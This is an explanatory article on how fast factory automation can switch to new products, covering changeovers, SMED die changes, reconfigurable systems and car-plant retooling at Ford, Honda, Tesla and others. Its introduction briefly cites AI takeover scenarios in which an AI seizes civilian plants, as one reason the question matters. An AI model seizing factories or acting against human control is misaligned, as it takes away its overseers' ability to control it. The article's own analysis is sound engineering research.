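# How quickly existing factory automation can be reconfigured for new products

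## What has to change before a factory can make something new?

Factory automation is the use of machines, and the controllers and software that run them, to do production work that people would otherwise do by hand. Its best-known machine is the industrial robot, a programmable arm that can weld, paint, lift or assemble. Around 4.7 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to an industry count reported in The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*. Reconfiguring this equipment means altering it to make a different product. An engineer can load a new program into a robot arm in very little time, but the owner of a highly automated factory cannot start making something else just by loading new programs everywhere.

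The robot arm is adaptable, but it is a small part of the system. It works with a gripper that fits certain components, fixtures that hold parts in exact position during machining or joining, feeders that present those parts in one orientation, and conveyors with a particular height and spacing. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that sequences the machines on a line, runs all this in an order that suits the current product. Reprogramming does not change the physical equipment. Most robots also do narrower work than their hardware would allow. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* describes their work as mostly hard-coded and repetitive, such as placing identical panels on identical car frames. In the 1980s, General Motors tried to run a plant in Saginaw, Michigan, without people. According to The Economist, its robots could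 not tell car models apart and botched the bumpers and the paint, and GM eventually closed it. Automation has improved a great deal since then, but it still handles a mix of products less easily than a long run of one.

Carmakers face the problem of converting a factory whenever they replace a model, and governments face it in wars and pandemics. It has also come up recently in forecasts about robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, counts refitted car plants among the quicker routes to mass production of robots in Western countries. It assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run things. Scenarios of AI takeover relax that assumption. In AI 2027, for instance, the United States uses a superintelligent AI to industrialise rapidly and build robots. In other scenarios an AI seizes civilian plants,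 and the outcome depends heavily on what those plants can make without their engineers.

### Changeover, retooling and conversion

A changeover switches a line between products it is already equipped to make. When a bottling plant switches from half-litre to one-litre bottles, for example, workers fit guides the plant already has and load a stored program.

Retooling a line means giving it new tooling and programs so that it can make a new product of the same kind. Tooling is the product-specific hardware of a line, such as dies, moulds, grippers and fixtures. *Future-proof facilities* (Kazmierski, 2023) describes how Honda retooled part of its plant in Alliston, Canada, to add the 2023 CR-V Hybrid to the Civic and petrol CR-V already built there.

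Conversion means re-equipping a plant to make a different kind of product. For example, WardsAuto reports that Tesla plans to switch some of its car capacity in Fremont, California, to humanoid robots.

The time one of these jobs takes is not evidence of how long another will take. A line that changes over in ten minutes can do so because somebody spent months beforehand designing and buying the second set of parts, so we can't use that time to estimate the changeover to a third product for which nobody has bought anything. Nor can we use the time to retool from one car to the next to estimate how long the same building would need to switch to robots or drones, because the paint shop may be useless for the new product and final assembly may be simpler.

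Published sources use these terms loosely, which makes them easy to confuse. *Reconfigurable Manufacturing Systems* (Koren, Heisel and colleagues, 1999) uses "conversion" for swapping tools, programs and fixtures between two batches, which is a changeover. Denain and Rivière write that a Ford plant "converted" from combustion to electric vehicles, which is a retool, since the plant already made vehicles and will continue to do so.

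### What a new product needs

At Honda, the work starts when engineers receive the design of a new model. They compare it with their existing equipment and identify what that equipment can't yet do. Then they write specifications and draw a layout. Integrators (firms or in-house teams that assemble automation from bought components) build and test the equipment, and the plant's own engineers get it running. Honda's Canadian plants have over 300 engineers and technicians, according to Kazmierski. The full list of steps for a product that is new to a plant is roughly as follows.

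1. A manufacturable design. This is information: shapes, materials and tolerances (how far each dimension may stray) that a production process can hit thousands of times over. A working prototype can fall well short of it, because a skilled fitter can file and shim parts that a line has to join without adjustment.
2. A process plan, which is also information. It sets the order of operations, the machine for each one, the time allowed at each station, the inspections and the safety requirements.
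3. Tooling. The drawings for dies, moulds, grippers and fixtures are information. The tools themselves are metal, and toolmakers have to cut them, try them out and correct them.
4. Robot and PLC programs. These are information too, though engineers usually finish them at the machine. Gašpar, Deniša and Ude (2020), in *A reconfigurable robot workcell for quick set-up of assembly processes*, report that programming the assembly sequence usually takes a significant portion of the set-up time. Their remedy was to let a user lead the arm through a motion by hand or with a joystick, and that requires an arm to lead.
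5. Parts and materials. This step is physical, and much of it happens in other companies, some of which may have to work through a similar list for their own component.
6. Installation, which is physical work. At Alliston it meant new fixtures and lift assists, changes to existing robot cells, extra robots, longer conveyors, and new conveyors for sub-assemblies of the hybrid's power unit.
7. Commissioning, the testing and correcting of installed equipment until it makes good parts reliably. Here the two kinds of work mix. Engineers measure what comes off the line, work out why it is wrong, and then change either a program or a piece of metal.
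8. Quality approval. The verdict is information, but it rests on measurements of real parts from the real line, so it has to wait for them.
9. Ramp-up, the period between the first saleable product and full planned output. It is mostly physical, and it includes people learning the job. Training assembly workers for a new model can take weeks at Honda.

In practice the steps overlap, and engineers sometimes have to repeat earlier ones. A fault found during commissioning can force them to revise the drawing of a fixture and wait for a toolmaker again.

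Koren and colleagues observed that reconfiguration gets harder the closer one comes to the "ironware". Programmers can change software freely, but someone has to physically rearrange mechanical and electrical parts, and hardware interfaces pose technical difficulties that agreeing on standards doesn't remove. Gašpar and colleagues designed a robot cell to make the physical changes as easy as they could, with a bolted steel frame, automatic tool exchange, and connectors that supply power, data and compressed air as soon as a module docks. They set it up for five different products, from car headlights to circuit boards. The robots and tool rack stayed in place, but other modules changed with each product, and a human worker often had to bring them in.

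Outsiders tend to overlook commissioning. Every joint between two pieces of equipment has a small error, and these errors add up along the line. On a car body line, a broken locating pin or a badly programmed robot can cause wind noise or a water leak in the finished car, and the station at fault may be several steps upstream of where the error shows. Koren and colleagues recommend measuring many points on a set of bodies, picking out those with large variation (a spread of more than about 2 millimetres, in their example), and grouping the ones that vary together, since a common pattern suggests a common cause. They plot data from a leading carmaker over the 48 weeks after a new assembly system was installed. With the method, variation fell faster and settled at a lower level. Better analysis therefore speeds up this physical step by reducing the number of rounds of trial and correction,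 though the factory still has to build bodies and measure them.

### Dedicated, flexible and reconfigurable systems

How much work these steps take depends on what the equipment's builders designed it for. Koren and colleagues, writing mainly about machining (cutting metal parts such as engine blocks), described two kinds of system then in use and a third they wanted to see.

A dedicated line is fixed automation, meaning machines whose hardware suits one product or a narrow family. It typically makes a single part, with several tools cutting or drilling it at once. This keeps output high and the cost per part low if there is enough demand to keep the line busy, but often there isn't. One study of a car-component maker found that its dedicated lines ran at 53% of capacity on average, partly because products at the start or end of their life sell in small numbers. The idle capacity could not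 be used for anything else.

A flexible manufacturing system consists of computer-controlled machine tools and other programmable equipment, and it can make a variety of parts in varying proportions. This flexibility makes the machines slow and expensive. They usually cut with one tool at a time, and their builders include every function that somebody might want because they do not know what the customer will make. Many manufacturers who bought such systems were unhappy with them. *Development of Changeable and Reconfigurable Manufacturing Systems* (Andersen, 2017) cites a 2001 survey in which companies had already discontinued about 20% of the flexible systems they installed in the 1990s.

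The reconfigurable manufacturing system was the proposed way out. Its designers plan from the outset for quick changes to its structure, hardware and software, so that the owner can add a spindle, an axis or a whole machine when the product or the demand changes. To keep the cost down they give up on making anything at all and settle for a part family. Koren (2006), in *General RMS Characteristics Comparison with Dedicated and Flexible Systems*, defines a family as parts with similar shapes, the same level of tolerances, the same processes and a similar cost. Cylinder heads for four-, six- and eight-cylinder engines are one. A cylinder head and a drone propeller would fail on every count. His comparison of the three systems comes to this:

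| | Dedicated line | Flexible system | Reconfigurable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of products | one part | general | one part family |
| Several tools at once | yes | no | yes |
| Output | high | low | high |
| Owner can add capacity | no | yes | yes |
| Lifetime cost | low, for a single part at full use | reasonable for many parts at low volume, otherwise high | medium, at medium to high volume |

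Koren's rule of thumb is that a dedicated line is the cheapest choice if it always runs at 75% of capacity or more and nobody expects the product to change. A flexible system is cheapest for small quantities, and a reconfigurable one is cheapest for large quantities in an uncertain market. This is why so much equipment is fixed, since a company that expects to make the same part for years would waste money on adaptability.

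The last column of the table deserves some suspicion because its judgments come from people who were promoting the idea. In 1999, Koren and colleagues stated that no system designed for reconfigurability existed yet. In 2017, Andersen cited Volkswagen, which had divided its production into standard modules across its plants, but found that documented successes were still scarce.

The idea of a design range, the set of products a line can make with changes its builders planned for, applies to any factory. Andersen similarly uses "flexibility" to mean a plant's ability to adjust quickly and with little effort within a range fixed in advance, and "reconfigurability" to mean the ability to extend that range. A changeover stays inside the design range, retooling usually goes somewhat beyond it, and a conversion leaves it altogether. Koren and colleagues wrote that reconfiguring a system that was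 not designed for it will be "lengthy and impractical". Whether it is impractical is a commercial judgement, and wars have changed what counts as practical, but it is harder to dispute that the process is lengthy.

### Three clocks

Reports about how long a factory took to switch products rarely specify which of at least three periods they cover. Downtime runs from the last old product to the restart of the line. Time from decision to first product runs from the company's commitment to the first unit it can sell. Time to full output starts at the same decision and ends when the plant reaches its planned rate, so it includes ramp-up. Koren and colleagues use a measure close to this last one, which they call manufacturing system lead-time. They considered it the bottleneck in bringing new products to market because computer-aided design had shortened product development, but nothing comparable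 had shortened the building of production lines.

At Ford's Louisville Assembly Plant in Kentucky, the retooling shutdown was expected to take up only part of the time between a new truck's announcement and its launch. In August 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that Ford would start selling a new mid-sized pickup in 2027, on a platform from a small team in California. A year later, Ford (2025) named Louisville as the plant that would assemble the truck, still with a 2027 launch, and Michigan Public's *Ford says it will roll out a cheaper electric pickup truck* (2025) gave the target as within 18 months. The plant kept building the Ford Escape and Lincoln Corsair until December 2025, as InsideEVs reported, and then shut down for retooling. The president of the local autoworkers' union had said beforehand that the shutdown could take upwards of 10 months and would idle about 2,300 workers,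 according to Electrek.

This one project therefore takes about 10 months, 18 months, or at least 28 months, depending on what is counted. The longest count starts with the announcement in August 2024, and the team in California was at work before that. Reaching full output will take longer still. Denain and Rivière cite Louisville as a plant that switched in 8–10 months, to support their estimate that a full assembly retool in the United States takes 6–10 months. But they published in April 2026, about four months into the shutdown, so the Louisville figure was still a plan, and it covered only downtime. Their figure of 8 months for Tesla's Shanghai factory measures a different period, from groundbreaking, when much of the planning is already done, to trial production, before the plant has a car to sell.

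Downtime can be much shorter than the total retooling time because most of the information work, and much of the toolmaking, happens while the old product is still in production. Kazmierski writes that retooling can take years at Honda, and often longer for a brand-new model than for a variant like the CR-V Hybrid, although the plant keeps building cars for most of that time. For a product that nobody has prepared for, downtime understates how long the change would take. The plant would stand idle, or keep making its old product, while engineers did the design, planning and toolmaking that Ford and Honda do beforehand.

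## How quickly do lines switch between products they are already equipped to make?

Published changeover times range from about 15 minutes to six hours. Equipment size explains less of this range than one might expect. A press crew can change a set of car-body dies in 16 minutes, while a machinist at a much smaller machine takes over three hours, about half of it spent looking for a document and waiting for an inspector.

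### Single-minute exchange of die

The best-known method for shortening changeovers is single-minute exchange of die (SMED). A die is a shaped steel tool that cuts or bends sheet metal in a press, and "single-minute" refers to the target of a single-digit number of minutes.

The Japanese industrial engineer Shigeo Shingo, in *A Revolution in Manufacturing*, divides changeover work into internal setup, which requires a stopped machine, and external setup, which doesn't. Unbolting the old die is internal and fetching the new one from storage is external, though in a badly organised shop workers only go to fetch it after the press has stopped. The method starts by separating the two kinds of task, so that workers do all the external ones while the machine is still producing. Then they make internal tasks external where they can, for example by heating a mould before it goes into the machine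 instead of waiting for it to warm up inside. Finally they speed up the remaining tasks by working in parallel, fitting quicker clamps and getting rid of adjustments.

According to the trade publication Reliable Plant, Shingo cut the setup of a 1,000-ton press at Toyota from four hours to an hour and a half in the 1960s, and a few months later to three minutes, without any capital spending. Toyota's engineers had already been working on faster die changes for years, so accounts differ on how much credit he deserves.

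It is hard to say how much a typical factory gains from SMED. A 1986 survey of 120 companies that used it put the average reduction in changeover time at 98%, but more recent case studies report much less. *Proposal for Streamlining the CNC Machine Changeover Process* (Sujová and Vysloužilová, 2025) cites a 33–35% reduction at a welding cell and puts the usual gain from organisational changes alone at 20–30%. Reviewers have gathered more than a hundred papers on the method, but they mostly sort them by industry and technique instead of pooling the times. Companies also have little reason to publish their failures, so even the lower figures may overstate the typical gain.

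### Measured changeovers

**Stamping presses.** *Case Study on the Description of the Implementation of SMED* (Costa, 2017) describes a press that makes car body parts at Volkswagen's Autoeuropa plant in Portugal. The press moves each sheet of steel through up to six dies, and the plant uses 28 sets of dies on it. At the end of a batch, sliding tables automatically carry the old dies out and bring the new ones in. The automatic steps take about 9 minutes. Five operators and two line leaders do the rest, including changing a robot's attachments and the grippers that pass parts from die to die.

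A refit costing about €5.4 million cut the time the press is stopped during a changeover from 22.3 to 15.7 minutes. The saving came from moving four manual tasks out of the stoppage and doing two others in parallel. Costa arrived after the refit and took the earlier figure from company records and interviews. The whole changeover takes about 25 minutes, including running down the old batch and testing the new one. The crew also spends about 94 minutes on preparation and clearing up while the press is running.

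Some improvements are much cheaper. Volkswagen Autoeuropa's *SMED Die Change* (2023) reports that the plant cut 3 minutes from each die change on another press line for €3,000, by replacing a set of part-specific devices for unstacking the steel sheets with a universal one. Die changes are slower in shops without special equipment. The Fabricator, a trade magazine, puts a conventional change, in which workers cart the die to the press and bolt it in, at 30 to 90 minutes, plus 15 to 30 minutes to set up an automatic feed. Kuvin (2011) reports a 70% reduction in die-change time on a large (3,000-ton) press in Kentucky that makes frame rails for pickup trucks and motor homes.

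**Injection moulding machines** melt plastic and force it into a mould. *Setup Time Reduction of Injection Moulding Machines at the Automotive Supplier Plasman* (Nouri, 2023) reports on changeovers filmed at a plant in Gothenburg that supplies Volvo. The moulds weigh 15 to 25 tons. Operators disconnect the hoses and heating cables, swap the moulds with an overhead crane and reconnect everything. They also replace the unloading robot's fixture and load new programs. Downtime per changeover fell from 150 minutes to 83.5 after the plant added a third operator, planned the work better and wrote new instructions.

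Moving tasks out of the stoppage saved only 13%, because most of the work needs a stopped machine. The starting time is also somewhat uncertain. The plant's log, which covers about three months, shows averages of 69 minutes between similar moulds and 107 minutes between dissimilar ones, both shorter than the first filmed change. Either that change was unusually slow or the log leaves out part of the work. Different operators carried out the second change, so the comparison is rough.

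Changing a mould took even longer at a packaging firm that makes bottle caps and other closures, at 365 minutes. *Set-Up Reduction in Injection Molding Process* (Kayis and Kara, 2007) lists every task in the change and classifies 130 of those minutes as work that could be done while the machine was running, such as filling out a checklist and informing the quality department. Some of the firm's moulds have up to thirty water lines, each with two hoses that technicians have to connect correctly. Kayis and Kara set a target of 73 minutes but don't report reaching it, and a shortage of technicians held the project back.

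**Machining centres.** A computer-controlled (CNC) machining centre cuts parts out of solid material with a series of rotating tools. Sujová and Vysloužilová filmed the changeover of one at a Slovak engineering firm, for the product the firm makes most often on it. The changeover took 3 hours 26 minutes, and the machine setter replaced the fixture, workpiece, cutting tools and program. Removing the old fixture and clamping the new one and the workpiece took only 25 minutes. The setter spent 41 minutes searching for the sheet with the clamping and program details, then waited 58 minutes for somebody to inspect the first part. Sujová and Vysloužilová report a 57% reduction, to about an hour and a half, but this is largely a forecast that relies partly on a clamp manufacturer's claim that its product saves at least 90% of the clamping time.

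On circuit-board lines, placement machines pick tiny components from reels held in feeders and set them on printed boards. To switch products, workers load the feeders into the right slots, change the solder-paste stencil and call up a new program. The items are light, but keeping track of them is difficult. *Setup time reduction for electronics assembly* (Trovinger and Bohn, 2005) reports that setups can use up as much as 50% of effective capacity. Trovinger and Bohn found that Shingo's ideas carried over from metalworking, but that operators also needed barcodes, wireless terminals and a database to manage thousands of different parts and feeders.

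The trade publisher I-Connect007 reported in July 2026 that leading contract manufacturers use SMED to get changeovers below ten minutes. They load feeders away from the line, wheel them up on carts, check them by barcode and employ dedicated setup technicians. These measures typically deliver 60–80% of the achievable saving, before any more advanced automation is added. Ten minutes is a goal for the best companies rather than an industry average.

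### Batch size and lost capacity

A slow changeover matters less when the factory makes more items before the next changeover. If the changeover takes *S* minutes and the machine then makes *n* items at *t* minutes each, the share of machine time lost is *S* / (*S* + *nt*).

Quality Digest gives the example of an eight-hour changeover followed by 100 items that take one minute each. Spread over the batch, the changeover raises the time per item from 1 minute to 5.8 and leaves the machine idle 83% of the time. Increasing the batch to 10,000 cuts the idle time to under 5%, but the factory then has to store the items until somebody wants them. Shortening the changeover to ten minutes instead cuts the idle time to 9% with the batch still at 100.

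By the same calculation, Autoeuropa needed batches of about 2,000 strokes before its refit to keep losses from die changes at 10%, and now needs about 1,400. This assumes the press runs at its target rate of 600 strokes an hour. Kren (2018) gives the example of a shop that changes dies twice a day, which loses half a shift if each change takes two hours but only 20 minutes if each takes ten minutes.

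Fast changeovers therefore make it affordable to produce small quantities of many products. They do nothing to lengthen the list of products.

### What the short times depend on

In all these cases, the die, mould, feeder or program already existed and had made good parts. I-Connect007's *The ROI of Setup Optimization* describes the ideal circuit-board setup as one where materials, feeders, programs and tooling all reach the line validated before the previous job ends.

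Changeovers take longer when preparation is incomplete. At the packaging firm, problems with machine programs regularly caused delays of more than an hour. Even with the right program, settings that worked in June could need changing in December. In a log from May 2006, the firm allowed six hours for a mould change for a new product, compared with two to four and a half hours for the other mould changes. The new product's change took eight hours, even though the mould was already available. The machines differed, so this is only weak evidence that new products take longer.

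Changeover speed also depends on the crew's practice. After the Autoeuropa refit, die changes at first became slower, averaging 26 minutes in February 2016, and did not settle at about 14 minutes until September. They slowed again when the press took over work from its twin, which made a different class of body part, even though the plant already made those parts and owned the dies. By April 2017 the average was 17 minutes, including a minute of repairs. Costa attributes the increase to extra tasks that the crew did not normally perform.

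Switching to a product takes much longer if its die or mould has not been made yet. Designers have to work out how the metal will spring back or the plastic will shrink before toolmakers can start repeated cutting and trials. Roughly, a simple mould takes several weeks, a large or complicated one takes a few months, and the dies for a car's outer panels can take most of a year. If a set of dies takes four months to make, that is more than 10,000 times as long as the 15.7 minutes the press at Autoeuropa stops for a die change.

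The trials can show that a mould needs to be modified. In *Six Sigma methods applied in an injection moulding company*, engineers varied five process settings to find a combination that worked for both cavities of a mould. No such combination existed, so they had to modify the mould and run the experiments again before they found one.

### What each machine can make

A machine can be capable of making a much wider range of products than its plant has the tooling for. An injection moulding machine will accept any mould that fits between its plates and suits its clamping force and the amount of plastic it can inject, but in practice it makes only what its owner has moulds for. The machine in Gothenburg had 15 moulds and made 29 items. The packaging firm had about 50 moulds and about 40 products in regular production, and it extended the range of some moulds by changing the inserts that form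 the part. Presses are similarly limited by the dies their owners have, and they can only work sheet metal.

Circuit-board lines can make a wider range of products in practice. Boards differ mostly in the program and components they require, so a new design needs a stencil and some reels rather than months of toolmaking. The bare boards and components still have to come from elsewhere, and a line that runs out of a particular chip can't make a substitute.

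Machining centres have the widest range of the four. Their cutting tools are largely standard, and the program sets the shape of the part. The same machine can cut a pump housing one day and a bracket the next if it has a new program and a suitable fixture, often an ordinary vice. Toolmakers also use machining centres to cut dies and moulds, so a plant that has them can make some of its own tooling if it has the designs and the time.

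Size, material and reach limit what a machining centre can make. The Slovak machine has a table 280 millimetres across, can travel 800, 600 and 500 millimetres along its three axes, and can only make shapes that a rotating cutter can reach. It produces single parts. A drone also needs motors, batteries, circuit boards and wiring, most of which no machining centre can produce, and it must then be assembled. Assembly can require specialised equipment even for very simple goods. The packaging firm finishes its products on separate automated machines, some of them custom-built lines, which according to Kayis and Kara have lengthy setups of their own.

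## Why can a car body line build only certain cars, and how long does retooling take?

A car body line can build only cars whose panels fit its fixtures and whose joints its welding robots can reach. Retooling for a new model has stopped car plants for periods ranging from a few weeks to about a year, depending largely on how much of the old line the carmaker could keep.

### What ties each station to the model

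A conventional steel car body consists of roughly 300 to 400 stamped parts, which robots join with several thousand spot welds. To make a spot weld, a robot squeezes overlapping sheets between two copper electrodes and passes a current that melts the sheets together. The finished body goes through the paint shop and then to final assembly, where it gets its engine or battery, wiring, glass and seats.

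The parts start in the stamping shop. A press can use many sets of dies, as at Autoeuropa, but each set has the shape of particular panels cut into it. Restyling a door therefore means making new dies or recutting the old ones.

In the body shop, robots or workers place the stamped parts in fixtures and weld them into sub-assemblies such as the floor and the body sides. A loose panel can slide in three directions and turn about three axes, so the fixture has to block six movements. Three pads under the panel block three of them. A round pin through a round hole blocks two more, and a second pin in a slot blocks the last. Large panels sag, so they need extra pads. Clamps hold the parts down while the robots weld. The pins are positioned to match the car's design and leave only a fraction of a millimetre of play, so if a new model's holes are 20 millimetres further along, the pins hit solid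 metal.

The sub-assemblies come together at the framing station. The floor arrives on a carrier, and two large steel frames, called gates, close in from the sides and hold the body sides against it. Robots then make just enough welds to fix the body's shape, which determines whether the doors will close properly and the windscreen will seal. Each gate is therefore covered in clamps and pins positioned to fit one body, so a gate made for a hatchback can't be used for a pickup truck.

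After framing, the shell holds its own shape, and robots further down the line add the remaining welds. These stations need fewer fixtures, so engineers can often adapt them to a new model by reprogramming the robots, as long as the weld guns can still reach the joints. A weld gun has two arms that close on both sides of a joint, like pliers, and the depth of the gap between them limits how far from the edge of a panel it can weld. If a new joint is too far in, engineers have to fit a larger gun, which the robot may not be able to carry.

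Conveyors limit the size of the car. Carriers support the body at set points on its underside, and the stations stand a fixed distance apart. Dan Sullivan, a former Nissan engineer, puts the usual spacing on a nose-to-tail assembly line at 28 to 30 feet for an 18-foot vehicle (quoted in Weber, 2025, *Next-Generation Line Layouts Improve Efficiency*). A longer vehicle takes up space that workers need to reach its front and rear. Conveyors cost thousands of dollars per foot, so carmakers have little reason to leave much extra space.

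The PLC identifies the incoming body, calls up the matching program in each robot, checks that the clamps have closed, keeps two robots out of the same space and releases the body when every robot has finished. A new model affects the timing as well as the programs. Suppose the line moves once a minute and a robot has 45 seconds for welding. At three seconds a weld, it can make 15 welds. If the new body needs 18 in the same area, engineers have to give three of them to another robot, which may have the wrong welding gun for them.

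Engineers can find many of these problems on a computer. Ford's *Increasing the Speed, Quality and Cost-Effectiveness of New Introductions*, from its 2007–08 company report, describes how the company built each new vehicle in a virtual plant, with every tool, robot and conveyor, at least a year before the first physical part existed. The final virtual test of the 2010 Ford Fusion and its two sister models found 29 potential problems. Ford called this a 95% improvement on a similar test four years earlier, which implies nearly 600 problems in the earlier test. Toolmakers still have to make the new gate or gun, but simulation makes them more likely to get it right the first time.

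### Body welding and final assembly

In high-volume plants, robots now make roughly 90–100% of the welds on a car body. In final assembly, automation usually covers only around 5–15% of the work. Both figures are rough, partly because some carmakers count welds or tasks and others count hours of labour. According to Ford (2026), the retooled Louisville plant will have more automation in final assembly than any other Ford plant, but the company gives no percentage.

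Final assembly is hard to automate because hoses and wiring bend and many parts have to go into awkward places inside a nearly complete shell. Tesla tried to automate much more of it for the Model 3, but later removed a complicated network of conveyors, and in 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the excessive automation a mistake. Electric cars should make the job somewhat easier, since they have no exhaust or fuel system and fewer hoses. Weber reports that they need up to 40% less labour than petrol cars.

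For a new model, engineers therefore have to replace or modify much of the body shop hardware that touches the car. They also change equipment in final assembly, but a lot of the work there is training people. Some Louisville workers have spent months practising at a Ford centre in Allen Park, Michigan. If carmakers automate more of final assembly, they will probably have more equipment to replace with each new model.

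### How far flexible body shops stretch

Carmakers can build more than one model on a body line in several ways. They can keep a set of gates for each body style and swap them automatically as the cars come through. They can fit robots with tool changers, so that one arm can use several welding guns or grippers. They can also replace fixed pins with motorised ones that move to a programmed position. Toyota's Global Body Line, introduced around 2000, uses a jig that comes down through the open top of the body and holds the sides from the inside, leaving the outside clear for the welding robots. With this system, Toyota needs far fewer precision fixtures per model.

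Much of a line's flexibility comes from the design of the cars. If designers put the locating holes in the same places on every model and keep the same order of assembly, the line can treat quite different-looking cars in much the same way. Assembly Magazine describes Ford's version of this as reprogrammable tooling in the body shop, standardised equipment in the paint shop and a common build sequence in final assembly. According to Ford's 2007–08 report, the company's Dearborn Truck Plant could make nine models. These models were related, though, and the plant might not have been able to build a tenth with a different underlying structure.

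An existing line can't build a new car that breaks one of these shared conventions, for example by being too long for the carriers or made of a different material. When Ford gave its F-150 pickup an aluminium body in 2014, it had to replace most of the spot welds with rivets and adhesive. It installed new body shops, and the launch required about 13 weeks of downtime across two plants.

Switching a car from petrol to electric power doesn't by itself prevent a line from building it. Sullivan claims in Weber's article that no manufacturer has successfully built both kinds of car in the same plant, but BMW's Munich plant seems to contradict this. It has built the electric i4 on the same line as petrol and diesel cars since 2021. The i4 has the same basic structure as its petrol relatives, so the same line can build it. For its new generation of electric-only cars, BMW built another body shop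 in Munich, on the site of a former engine factory, while the plant kept making its existing models.

Large aluminium castings change what a carmaker has to replace when it switches to a new vehicle. *Ford casts 5,000 'unicastings' for Fathom EV truck in Tesla-style shift* (Lambert, 2026) reports that each of Ford's new electric pickups will have two castings, one at the front and one at the rear, in place of 146 separate parts. Ford no longer needs the fixtures and robots that would have joined those parts. But because the mould determines the casting's shape, a vehicle with a different front structure would need another very large mould. The process is also demanding. Ford injects molten aluminium at about 700°C, quenches, trims and machines each part, then checks it with X-rays, optical scans and measurements in a climate-controlled room.

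### Reported retooling times

Published retooling times cover very different amounts of work.

| Plant | New product | Reported time | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's traditional powertrain plants, 2007–08 report | different engine or gearbox | 12–18 months | downtime |
| Ford's flexible systems, same report | entirely new vehicle architecture | 2–6 weeks | downtime |
| Ford Kentucky Truck, about 2009 | two SUVs from another Ford plant | about 7 weeks | retooling work, probably including downtime |
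| Fiat Chrysler Windsor, 2015 | new minivan, alongside the old ones | 14 weeks | downtime until the old models restarted |
| Fiat Chrysler Windsor, 2015–16 | same minivan | about a year | start of the shutdown to arrival in showrooms |
| Tesla's four car plants, 2025 | refreshed Model Y | several weeks | lost production |
| GM Fairfax, 2025 | new Chevrolet Bolt | about 10 months | downtime |
| Ford Louisville, 2025–26 | electric pickup | over 11 months so far | downtime |
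| Ford Louisville, planned | same pickup | about 12–15 months | end of old production to first prototypes with production parts |

The figures in the first two rows don't isolate the effect of flexible equipment, because one is for powertrain plants, which machine and assemble engines and gearboxes, while Ford's figure covers new whole-vehicle architectures. Ford was also making a case for its own investment in flexibility. Flexible equipment is still a plausible cause of the difference, since Ford reported that traditional equipment often became obsolete when the product changed. Retooling a flexible system for a new architecture cost about 25–30% as much as changing just the body and floor on a traditional system.

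The seven-week changeover at Kentucky Truck also relied heavily on work that Ford had already done. The plant was adding the Expedition and Navigator, which Ford had been building near Detroit, so both vehicles had finished designs and a production process that worked. Ford shipped in a flexible body shop from a closed plant in Norfolk, Virginia, and further components from the Michigan plant. Before production in Michigan ended, experienced Kentucky workers went there to watch workers assemble the two SUVs, then came back to train their colleagues. They probably brought back some tacit knowledge, which is know-how that workers have but nobody has written down.

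The project cost $200 million. Replacing a model can be expensive even at a plant that already makes its predecessor. Autobody News' *Ford Invests $500M in Kentucky Plant for New 2025 Expedition Production* reports that Ford invested $500 million in the plant for the latest redesign.

The plant in Windsor, Canada, is the best-documented of the older cases. *Transforming a Historic Auto Plant*, an article in Structure magazine by a Fiat Chrysler engineer, describes the work month by month. The company built extra minivans beforehand so that dealers would have stock. Over the Christmas holiday, before the long shutdown, contractors strengthened columns from 1928 and used a 600-ton crane to lift about 200 pieces of steel over the roof. They were making room for a conveyor that would not fit inside the plant, which returned empty carriers to the start of the line.

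Production stopped in mid-February 2015 for dozens of projects, including a larger pit for the wheel-alignment stations. The schedule set demolition for February, construction for March, equipment installation for April and commissioning for May. Contractors worked around the clock and used a fast-hardening concrete that let them continue after about a day. Manufacturing Automation (2015) reported a total cost of $2 billion and a search for up to 500 electricians for the three months of work.

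When the plant restarted at the end of May, it went back to building the old minivans. The new one, the Chrysler Pacifica, reached showrooms in early 2016. The 14 weeks were enough to refit the plant, but the company needed months more preparation before it could sell the new minivan. It could do that work while earning money from the old one.

A minor refresh can also lead to weeks of lost production. Tesla said in its production report for the first quarter of 2025 that switching to an updated Model Y had lost it several weeks of production across all four of its car factories. The update had new front and rear styling and a revised interior but was still recognisably the same car. Tesla made about 363,000 vehicles in the quarter, 16% fewer than a year earlier, though weak demand may account for some of the fall.

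At the other end of the range, General Motors stopped making cars at its Fairfax plant in Kansas in January 2025 and began producing the new Chevrolet Bolt there late that year. The gap lasted about ten months, even though the company had already built an earlier Bolt elsewhere and electric vehicles with similar components.

### Ford's Louisville plant

Ford's retooling of Louisville has taken longer. By early December 2026, the plant had been out of production for almost a year and had not built any trucks for sale.

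*Ford's Historic Louisville Assembly Plant To Shut Down For EV Transformation* (Kothari, 2025) gave 17 December 2025 as the plant's last day of work. Crews then unbolted and removed the machinery, and by February 2026 only the shell of the building was left. According to Ford, the demolition produced nearly 25,000 tons of scrap metal, which filled 2,618 truckloads.

The crews poured 230,000 square feet of new concrete for the final assembly equipment, an area equal to about 8% of the plant's floor space. They also built a new overhead truss system and installed 17,000 feet of conveyor. The old conveyors were of little use because Ford was abandoning the single assembly line. In the new layout, which Ford calls an assembly tree, workers use three separate lines to build the front of the truck, the rear, and the battery with the seats on top, then join the sections near the end. Ford budgeted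 about $2 billion for the plant.

Ford had rebuilt its Louisville plant before, between the end of 2010 and 2012, and promoted it as its most flexible high-volume plant, able to make up to six different vehicles. But that flexibility covered conventional vehicles on a conventional line, and Ford could not keep the equipment when it changed both. The new plant is also designed for a limited range of vehicles. Farley (2025), in *Ford is Reinventing Vehicle Assembly and Why America Should Care*, describes the electric platform as flexible enough for trucks, cars "and everything in between". If that is right, retooling for the next vehicle on the platform should take much less time than for this one.

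On 13 August 2026, Ford told the motoring site InsideEVs that it had finished converting its Louisville plant in under a year (Kothari, *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck*). About an hour after the article appeared, Kothari updated it to report that Ford now said the work was still under way. Possibly crews had installed most of the equipment but engineers had not finished commissioning it. Ford wrote that day that it was on track to start building prototypes of the truck, the Fathom, from production-qualified parts in the first quarter of 2027. Trucks for customers would follow later that year.

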